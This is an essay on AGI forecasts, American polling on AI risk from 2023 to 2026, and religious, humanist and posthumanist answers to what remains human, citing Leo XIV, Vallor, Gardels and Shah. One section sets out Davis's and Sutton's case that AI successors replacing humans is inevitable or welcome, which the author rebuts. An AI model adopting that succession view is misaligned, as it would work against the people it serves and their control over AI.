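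Some of the predictions that sounded like hype in 2024 have come true. Amodei wrote that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems and might arrive as early as 2026. In November 2026 mathematicians had an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove since 1859. His medical predictions included a doubling of the human lifespan. That has not happened, but he did not expect it until years after powerful AI arrived.

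These results weaken several of the critics' claims. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI was not technically feasible. The AI Now Institute cited scholars who held that large models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. Someone could still call the new proof a remix of older mathematics, but by that standard most human proofs are remixes too. The institute also dismissed FrontierMath as a test of a very narrow ability to answer closed questions. The institute was right that a high score on such a test is not a cure for cancer, but the ability turned out to be much less narrow than the institute supposed.

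The institute also relied on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may have been right, since companies have changed their methods as well as making their models bigger. But anyone who took the survey to mean that little would change soon was badly misled. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* also reports that 77% would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Better AI doesn't refute that view, because it is a judgment about what researchers ought to do.

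The arguments about power have held up best. O'Sullivan says his case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives. If the technology disappoints, a few companies have gained enormous influence through a false promise, and the public may have to pay for some of their failed investments. If it works, the same companies control machines that can do much of the world's thinking, and it matters even more who oversees them. Anthropic's redactions show how difficult oversight is, because even when secrecy is justified, the public has to rely on the company and the evaluator it chose. Critics who insist that AI is a sham therefore needlessly weaken their argument about power.

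### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Both positions have strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but predict a different course, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts.

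The dispute is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly the use of coal was doubling and proposed a law of acceleration for history. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns closely resembles Adams's law.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time. In 2005 Modis used an S-curve to make what he called a notional forecast that internet use would level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%.

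Fisher and Severini reduce the question to whether innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles to further progress. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress slows. If the two grow at the same rate, progress stays steady, and if innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates. One well-known study by economists supports the skeptics. It found that research productivity in the United States has halved about every 13 years, so a given amount of progress takes more and more effort.

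METR's estimate is compatible with that study. Progress can speed up even while each idea gets harder to find if the number of researchers grows fast enough, and the number of AI agents doing research can grow much faster than universities can train people. How long the speedup lasts depends on whether the agents also remove other bottlenecks, such as slow experiments and shortages of chips and electricity. The estimate also can't show whether Kurzweil or Modis is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth.

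## What the public hopes and fears, 2023 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans said in polls that they worried about AI threatening human survival. Just a few months earlier, few had ranked AI among their most important issues. Many of those who feared AI also had high hopes for it.

### Polls from September 2026

In a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Some 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. The same month, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed.

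CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about scientific advances and wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. In that poll, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

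The Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers as highly.

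Few polls mention superintelligence by name. The communications firm Bryson Gillette used the term in a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

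Only 26% of Politico's respondents considered AI company leaders' warnings about AI a marketing stunt, but 74% of Quinnipiac's had little or no trust in those leaders. James O'Sullivan suspects that the leaders hoped their warnings would make people accept them as guardians. If so, the public has accepted that AI is dangerous without accepting them in that role.

### How the question changes the answer

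The phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even small risks, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be very concerned. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked about likelihood in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. September's warnings may explain part of the gap between 27% and 73%, but the same person could easily answer yes to Quinnipiac's question and no to Jain's.

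Support for halting AI development also depends on which alternatives people are given:

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for what American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI; 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause now, or keep building for the potential benefits | 48% pause |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
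| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, even with mistakes | 77% slowly; 23% quickly |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found about twice as much support for a halt as Quinnipiac did. Quinnipiac's question also offered a slowdown, which many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer. The question in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) gave a drawback for each side, but "mistakes along the way" probably sounds worse than a delay.

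Similar differences appeared in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast and 30% thought its pace was fine. In another organization's poll that year, 72% preferred to slow it down. Evidently, people can find the current pace acceptable and still choose a slower one when a poll offers that option.

Some changes in wording matter less. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer. Sixteen percent chose it, but 63% still said "too quickly", almost the same share as in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Fewer people chose "about right" or "too slowly" than in that poll, so those who think AI is moving too fast seem fairly sure of it.

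### Extinction beside jobs and misuse

People worry more about what other people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. An October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about more specific dangers. According to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI being used to hack secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses. Both shares are larger than the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about survival.

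Privacy is also a major concern. In a Fox News poll of voters that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, a wider gap than for jobs (56% to 21%).

Jain's poll is the best evidence that fear of extinction from AI is shallow. Of the 27% of voters who thought AI would probably end humanity, only about one in thirteen put AI among their two most important issues. Among all voters, 6% did.

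The poll's title goes too far in saying these people "don't care". The 6% covers every kind of worry about AI, so fear of losing a job had not moved AI up many lists either. Voters may also have been thinking of an extinction centuries away, or have seen nothing they or their representatives could do about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), named jobs, including his own, as his main concern. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

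People also tend to think that the harm will happen to somebody else. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a national survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society but only 24% considered it that risky for themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the same pattern for work. Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers didn't expect to lose their own jobs. Extinction would affect respondents too, but it can seem just as remote if it is far enough in the future.

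### Hope and fear in the same people

Most published results give one percentage per question, so they don't directly show how many people hold both a hope and a fear, but they can be used to calculate a minimum. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 71% of adults thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers. Those shares add to 149%, so at least 49% must have believed both.

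| Survey | Hope or good motive | Fear or bad motive | Share holding both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May 2026 | Companies want scientific and medical advances: 71% | Companies want to replace workers: 78% | 49% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI will let humanity push beyond its current limits: 66% | AI will make it too difficult to say what is human: 64% | 30% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Unintended outcomes will be valuable: 52% | Unintended outcomes will be harmful: 70% | 21% |
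| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Excited about AI: 35% | Concerned about AI: 80% | 15% |

The Quinnipiac figures are from Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The real overlaps are probably larger than these minimums. The second row shows that at least three in ten Americans see AI both as a tool that extends human power and as a threat to what counts as human.

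People can also hope for medical progress and want AI slowed down. The 77% in the Axios Harris poll accepted a delay to breakthroughs, which suggests they thought the benefits were real but were willing to wait. However, most Americans had qualms about AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, according to a Pew survey reported in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026). People might want AI to discover drugs but still want a human doctor to prescribe them.

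Many people who use AI every day still worry about it. In a summer 2026 survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users said they were worried.

People are also unsure whether AI is a tool or something more. Eom and colleagues found that 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Only 20% thought that these systems can tell right from wrong, yet 65% thought they should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Some may have meant that the companies should be held responsible. Others seem to blame the machine even though they don't think it understands blame, roughly as Robert did with Merlin on the beach.

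### Worries about being human

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* comes closer than polls about jobs and survival to showing whether AI unsettles people's idea of themselves. In June 2025, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% expected AI to do harm and 5% expected it to help. Pew also asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. About a quarter of them said AI would weaken human skills and connections, which was a more common answer than losing control of AI, losing jobs or any other concern.

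That is good evidence that ordinary people, not only writers, worry about what AI will do to human beings. The worry ranks high when people answer in their own words, but pollsters could easily miss it if they offered only a list of practical dangers.

The worry that students will stop thinking for themselves is different from the worry that AI threatens human uniqueness. The first is a fear that people will lose an ability through lack of practice, while the second comes from hurt pride that a machine has the ability at all. A parent could have the first worry while being quite sure that no machine will ever be creative.

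The "too difficult to say what is human and what is not" statement in Eom and colleagues' survey is closer to threatened uniqueness, and resembles the statement about blurred boundaries that Xu and colleagues used to measure distinctiveness threat. Eom and colleagues found that 64% agreed with their statement, nearly as many as the 70% who expected harmful unintended outcomes. About 21% agreed strongly, slightly more than agreed strongly about harmful outcomes.

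People may have meant something more practical by agreeing with that statement, though. A person who can't tell a fake video from a real one, or a chatbot from a customer service agent, also finds it hard to say what is human. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text. People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them, whatever the subject, but that can't fully explain the result, because only 40% agreed that AI would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't.

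Many people may not feel outranked by AI, whatever it has done in mathematics, because they don't think it has surpassed them. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people at tasks ranging from driving to giving medical advice, but still judge it worse overall.

For a 2025 study, *Being Human in 2035*, Elon University in North Carolina surveyed about 300 technology experts on how AI would change twelve human traits. They expected mostly harm to nine of them, including empathy, deep thinking, mental well-being and people's sense of identity and purpose. They expected mostly gains in the other three: curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The experts were hopeful about creativity, while the public was gloomy. But Elon invited people who already think about technology's future, many of whom write about it for a living, so their concern about purpose doesn't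 show that the public shares it. A national poll that listed loss of purpose alongside loss of human uniqueness, job loss and misuse would be much better evidence on this than any of these surveys.

### Other countries and AI experts

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the typical country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The United States and Italy had the highest share who were more concerned, at 50%, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16%. Polls that offer only hope or fear leave out the mixed answer, which was the most common. The question was about AI in daily life, so South Koreans might still worry about superintelligence.

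Pew also asked the American public and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024, before the strongest recent evidence of what AI can do appeared.

| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

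The experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn a good living from it. Their optimism is therefore weak evidence that the public is wrong, particularly about jobs, because someone can know how a model works without knowing how employers will use it.

Experts are less reassuring about extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI. That should be less likely, since it is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so wording affects experts' answers too. Their estimates can't be compared directly with Politico's results, because a researcher who says 5% might call that chance either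 small or moderate.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their reply led to the broader criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. This criticism assumes that attention is limited, so that people who worry about extinction worry less about biased software or false news.

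Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

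The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, as they should have if the charge were right. Participants in general were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi had enough participants that they would probably have noticed any important distraction effect. But reading a few headlines is little exposure compared with years of coverage, and people can easily say that they are concerned about ten things at once. A legislative committee has to choose which hearings to hold, and an editor has to choose what to print. The experiments are good evidence against a distraction effect on the public's concern, but they leave open whether there is one in politics and journalism, where attention is scarce.

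Polls from autumn 2026 show the same pattern. After warnings throughout September about the end of humanity, large majorities still told ABC News that they saw high risks of hacking and job losses. No one can know how they would have answered if there had been fewer warnings.

### Changes since 2023

Only repeated questions are much use for tracking changes in opinion, because differences in wording can also change the answers. Monmouth University asked in 2015 and again in January 2023 whether people worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. The second poll took place two months after ChatGPT's release, but before GPT-4 and the best-known public warnings.

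The share of people telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. GPT-4, the pause letter and a public statement by AI leaders about extinction all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while millions of people were trying chatbots, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology.

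In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by March 2026 (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*). The share who expected more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% over the same period (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Many more people were using AI by then. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor explanation for the souring mood, and concern about jobs is a better one, especially among the young. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

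The warnings of September 2026 are not a good explanation either, since Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 53% that month, slightly lower than in March. The warnings may have increased fear of extinction without changing what people expected from AI in their own lives.

Rutgers University found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it was 46%. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Donald Trump, who opposed strict regulation of AI, had returned to the presidency in the meantime, so many people were probably judging the technology partly by the politicians who supported it. Majorities of both parties still wanted the government to regulate AI strictly.

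## Religious, humanist and posthumanist answers to what remains human, 2024 to 2026

Eom and colleagues found that most Americans think AI will make it too difficult to say what is human. People usually define what is human by naming something only humans can do. In *A blooming tree*, Schneider considers this risky because the chosen ability may stop being exclusively human, as happened with using language, doing complex math and writing college essays. He would rather base human value on "the mystery of being human". No machine can undermine that by passing a test, but it gives little guidance to anyone deciding what machines should do.

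Others gave more definite answers, some based on very old ideas. The Berggruen Institute's magazine issue *Noema VII* (2026) suggests that AI and biotechnology are reviving religious and ethical questions about where humanity came from and where it is going.

### Leo XIV's encyclical

The most prominent religious answer is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal teaching letter on AI. Leo XIV signed it on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the condition of industrial workers.

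In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) credits technology with greatly improving how people live and calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. He does not see technology as an enemy of humanity, but he worries about who controls it. He says governments used to guide innovation, but private companies with more resources than many governments now guide it, while most people watch from a distance and hope it turns out well.

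He compares two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel want to make a name for themselves, and they have "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". They end up scattered and unable to understand one another. Nehemiah, an official of the Persian king, rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section to repair. The comparison is about who builds and for what purpose, so it would apply to a superintelligence even if it worked perfectly and obeyed its owners.

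In paragraph 99 Leo denies that AI understands or has a conscience. In Catholic teaching, conscience is a person's judgment that an act is right or wrong, which the person is bound to follow. A chatbot can answer a moral question sensibly without being bound by its answer. Conscience also differs from consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, since a fish may feel pain without ever judging its own conduct.

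Leo bases the equal dignity of all people on their creation in the image of God, so his account of human worth doesn't depend on what AI lacks. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican offices published in January 2025, explains that on this view a person's worth "does not depend on possessing specific skills", and an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else. A newborn baby does worse than a chatbot at nearly everything AI companies measure, but Catholics don't conclude that the baby is worth less. By the same reasoning, a machine that beat every human at every task would not lower anyone's worth.

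People who don't believe in God have no reason to accept Leo's premise, but many accept something close to his conclusion. They don't think a chess champion should have more votes than a bad player, or that a woman loses her rights when she develops dementia. They need another explanation of why ability doesn't determine worth, but their view doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything.

AI also raises a difficulty within Christian theology, because theologians disagree about how humans bear God's image. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that they bear it chiefly in their intellect. On that view, a machine with a real intellect might bear it too, so Leo's denial that AI understands would matter a great deal. Other theologians, such as Karl Barth in the twentieth century, found the image in people's relationships with God and one another, which a machine that reasons better than humans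 would not affect. Even on Aquinas's view, humans would not lose the image by sharing it with a machine.

Leo deals with the practical losses separately in Chapter Four, which covers unemployment, the value of work and people's freedom from surveillance and dependence. He needs to cover them because people who lose their jobs to machines still need an income, even though they keep their dignity.

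Later in Chapter Three, under the heading "What must not be lost", Leo criticizes transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, as Moravec and Kurzweil hoped to do. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* explains its appeal. In the Bible, people are condemned to painful childbirth, hard work and death. Technology has already eased much of this, and transhumanists want to continue until they have ended all "involuntary suffering". Posthumanist views deny that humans have a central or fixed place, and some posthumanists welcome non-human successors.

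Leo treats limits as part of human greatness. He says that the authentic way to become "more than human" is through grace, the help that God freely gives. A transhumanist can ask which limits he thinks people should accept. The Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals and doesn't ask patients to accept disease as a human limit, so it needs a reason to treat aging differently. Leo's position is stronger if he means that a longer and faster life isn't necessarily a better one. Moravec and Vinge, who took immortality seriously, both expected that people who became immortal would eventually stop being themselves.

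### Vallor and the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, who teaches the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, defends human worth without relying on God. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to calling machines "superhuman". In September 2023 she raised this with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

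She reasons that something superhuman would have to be more than human. People solve problems, but they also feel pain, joy, fear and love, and have a sense of their place in the world. Anyone who calls a machine more than human because it solves problems better has therefore reduced the human to a problem solver. She thinks both enthusiasts and doomsayers do this, and that it hides what people care about most about being human.

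The usual definitions of AGI, based on paid work or cognitive abilities, leave out most of what Vallor lists, but this doesn't imply that what they leave out is worthless. A crane has superhuman strength, and people don't think less of dockworkers because of it. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence explicitly left open whether such an intellect would have experiences, so he could agree with Vallor that a superintelligence might not be more than human in her sense.

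Experiments can test whether talk of superhuman machines harms people. In a passage of her book quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, Vallor fears that people will gradually lose moral and political confidence in themselves and each other. She expects them to hear constantly that humans are "less valuable than our AI mirrors". Kim and McGill's experiments give this fear only limited support. AI that seemed to feel made people see others as less human, but a merely intelligent program, the kind of machine Vallor has in mind, did not. Years of hearing about such machines could still affect people differently from a few minutes of reading.

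Even if Vallor is right about human worth, she has not answered the worry about displacement. Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, warns that humans are about to stop being the most intelligent beings on Earth "in any meaningful functional sense of the word". "Functional" here refers to what a machine can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. A program that feels nothing can still take a translator's job or run a weapon. The gorillas in Bostrom's comparison presumably feel pain and affection, yet their survival still depends on people.

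Vallor acknowledges these dangers and agrees with Bengio that governments urgently need to control powerful, unreliable systems. Her argument may also reduce displacement indirectly, because an employer who thinks of nursing as a list of tasks will replace nurses more readily than one who thinks patients need somebody to care about them. An expert comment published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center describes how officials at Vanderbilt University used a chatbot to write a message of consolation after a mass shooting at another university, and later had to apologize. Even a beautifully written message could have offended people, because they expected its senders to have thought about the dead.

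That protects only work in which people want a human to care. Most people who need a bridge or a tax return want it to be right. The British magazine Prospect published an essay on whether there is any value in humans doing the tasks that keep society running once machines do them better. There may be, since citizens on a jury take part in governing themselves, which they would not do if a machine reached the same verdict. But nobody has to pay people for work just because it is good for them.

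A commentator on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, complains that Vallor proclaims the greatness of being human without considering what a human being is. This is a little unfair, because she names consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. But these are distinguishing traits of the kind Schneider warned against. Vallor states as fact that an AI tool is "dark inside". Someone who thinks the brain is a kind of machine will ask why another machine couldn't have experiences. If one did, it would have some of what she says makes humans more than problem solvers.

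### Humanity as a stage

Some writers think humanity's purpose may be to produce something greater than itself. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, discusses Elon Musk's 2014 remark that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that prepares a computer's main system at startup and then has no further function. In 2025 Musk wrote that humans increasingly appeared to fill that role.

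Davis admits that such a future would be hard on humans. Machines would control most resources and make decisions that people couldn't understand, and any remaining humans would rightly feel marginalized. But she finds awe in Musk's remark, because humanity would have played a small and essential part in a cosmic process. She adds that people often prepare the way for others, as the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island did.

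The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from trial and error, gave a more systematic argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no common authority that could agree on how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed today's humans, and that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

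The conclusion is less certain than he suggests, since governments have sometimes agreed to restrict a dangerous technology without a common authority over them. Even if it were certain, people wouldn't have to welcome it, just as they don't have to welcome their own deaths. Davis similarly argues that humans can probably do nothing to make superintelligence go well, because by definition it will act in ways they can't conceive of. But superintelligence is defined by how well it thinks, not by its goals, which people may be able to influence before it exists.

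The comparison with parents and immigrants has a more serious flaw. Immigrants chose to make sacrifices for children they loved, and those children could enjoy the result, but billions of people alive now have not agreed to give up their position to machines, which might not enjoy anything. Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with no conscious being to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If humans are creating such a society, the loss would be enormous, however much the machines achieved.

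Supporters of succession can reply that preferring humans to machines is mere prejudice. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, the Google co-founder Larry Page once accused Musk of being biased toward his own species. Page had a point, because a conscious machine's suffering would matter even though it was made of silicon. But that is a reason to treat such machines well, which people can do without giving them control of the world.

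### Already post-human

Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, thinks people have misunderstood what a human is. In *We Are Already Post-Human* (2026), he relies on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who rejects the Enlightenment picture of a human being as a separate individual with rational free will. People have always depended on their surroundings, including the bacteria in their gut, without which they would die. Hayles believes they now depend on computing devices such as chips and routers in much the same way. If these all crashed, nobody could fly aircraft, transport food or run the stock market.

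Hayles therefore describes thinking and deciding as activities of whole networks of people and machines, which she calls "cognitive assemblages". Gardels concludes that humans are already post-human because they belong to these networks. In an earlier essay, he wrote that what it means to be human changes continually as people interact with nature and with the technology and culture they make. On this view, humanity has no fixed essence that a machine could take away.

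Gardels also quotes Kevin Kelly, who says "we are already in the Singularity". Both mean a gradual fusion of people and machines, not the sudden break that Vinge expected. Kelly adds that the singularity is always near but stays on the horizon. A prediction like that can never be proved wrong, so it doesn't help anyone prepare.

One problem with Gardels's argument is that people can depend on machines without merging with them, just as a city can depend on a reservoir for its survival without merging with it. If Hayles is right that humans were never self-contained, "post-human" is also an odd name for people today, since they have not stopped being anything they once were. The comparison with gut bacteria is too reassuring, because people and their bacteria need each other, while machines that could build and repair themselves would not need people. Butler's confidence that machines would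 treat their human servants kindly had the same weakness.

The account also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Damage's *After the Death of the Subject, Hatred of the Human* laments the loss of the "freely thinking and autonomously acting moral agent" on whom modern politics depends. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, a network of people and machines may have made the decision, but the applicant still needs to know which person can reverse it. A posthumanist could answer that societies assign responsibility by agreement and can keep assigning it to people even when nobody decides alone.

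Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, reaches a more political conclusion from a similar starting point. Following Donna Haraway, a historian of science, he says that humans have always been cyborgs because they developed together with their tools, so there was never a pure, pre-technical human whom machines could corrupt. He calls language models profoundly "human" because they consist of the work of writers and artists and of the badly paid people who correct their output. He fears that a few companies will own these models and use them to control everyone else. He thinks films about robots that become conscious have left people unprepared for systems that take over without consciousness.

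Leo has the same worry about private power, but unlike Portella, he thinks humans have a fixed nature. Portella also claims that AI can't reason in any meaningful sense. That is very hard to defend given the new mathematics AI produced in the months after his June 2026 essay, but his argument about ownership doesn't depend on it.

### Godlike humans

In a *New York Times* column on October 25, 2026, Thomas Friedman said that humans have become "godlike as a species". The science journalist Sonia Shah replied two days later in *The Divine Human* (Shah, 2026), where she identifies seven reasons in his column and rejects all of them.

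| Friedman's reason for calling humans godlike | Shah's reply |
|---|---|
| They have made AI brains "greater" than their own and freed them from biology | A brain is part of a body that senses, heals and forms bonds, and AI still needs water, energy and minerals |
| The internet has made them nearly omniscient | A quarter of people and all other species are offline |
| They are the first species to create a new climate era | Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere about two billion years ago and caused a major extinction |
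| They have created cyberspace, where everyone is connected and no one is in charge | Flocks of starlings and schools of fish also coordinate without a leader |
| Their nuclear weapons could destroy the planet | A major nuclear war would probably wipe out about 30% of marine animals and a similar share of land vertebrates |
| Deep learning reveals mysteries that only the creator knew | Nobody can tell whether a creator knew the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem |
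| They will soon be able to create anything from the molecules up | They may also learn to fly by flapping their arms |

Shah refutes the claims that humans were first or have connected everybody. Her comparisons with animals are less convincing about AI itself. Spiders may extend their intelligence through their webs, as she says, but no web has solved a problem that spiders had failed to solve for a century. People also know that they are changing the atmosphere, as the cyanobacteria did not, and this makes them more responsible than bacteria, though not divine.

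A larger problem with Friedman's argument is that most of his reasons concern power, and people expect more than power from a god. AI developers don't fully understand the systems they make and can't reliably control them. According to Jared Yates Sexton's *The Tired Priests of Capitalism* (2026), Friedman also wants humanity to write its own Ten Commandments for the AI age, which suggests he doesn't trust this godlike species to behave well without them. Sexton's own complaint is that Friedman acts as a priest for politicians and investors, assuring them that AI is inevitable and that profiting from it is moral.

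Shah traces the hope of becoming divine through technology to Victorian thinkers who realized, after Darwin, that humans might direct their own evolution, and who considered eugenics as one way to do it. This history is a good reason to ask who would decide which traits to improve, but it doesn't show that every later transhumanist shares the eugenicists' aims.

Friedman thinks AI raises humans because they made it, while Noah Smith thinks humans will fall to second place because the machines will be more intelligent. Both use intelligence to decide who ranks highest. Shah rejects the ranking. She regards humans as one intelligent species among many, with or without AI, and never thought they held a higher place to lose. Freud counted Darwin's theory among the great blows to human pride. AI does much less damage to the pride of someone who, like Shah, has fully accepted that blow.

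### If a machine did everything

One way to compare these writers is to ask what would be lost if a machine could do everything a person can. Most don't discuss exactly this case, but their arguments imply answers.

| Position | What would be lost | Would it matter whether the machine was conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | No one's worth, but perhaps people's work and freedom | Not for human worth |
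| Vallor | People's confidence in themselves, if they judge themselves by tasks | Yes, because she says machines lack experience |
| Davis and Sutton | Humanity's leading role, in exchange for what its successors achieve | Yes, because otherwise nobody might benefit |
| Hayles and Gardels | An independence that people never really had | Not much, since they are concerned with how people and machines depend on each other |
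| Portella | Control over work and public life, if a few companies own the machine | No |
| Friedman | Little human glory, since humans made the machine | No |
| Shah | A belief in human superiority that was already false | Only partly, since she rejects superiority over animals too |

The question of what remains human is difficult partly because "everything a person can do" may or may not include feeling. A machine could take over reading bedtime stories to a child from her father, with a better voice than his and without ever getting tired. If it felt nothing, she would no longer be read to by someone who loves her, though a recording might not show the difference. She would lose less if the machine did love her, but she would still lose that time with her father.

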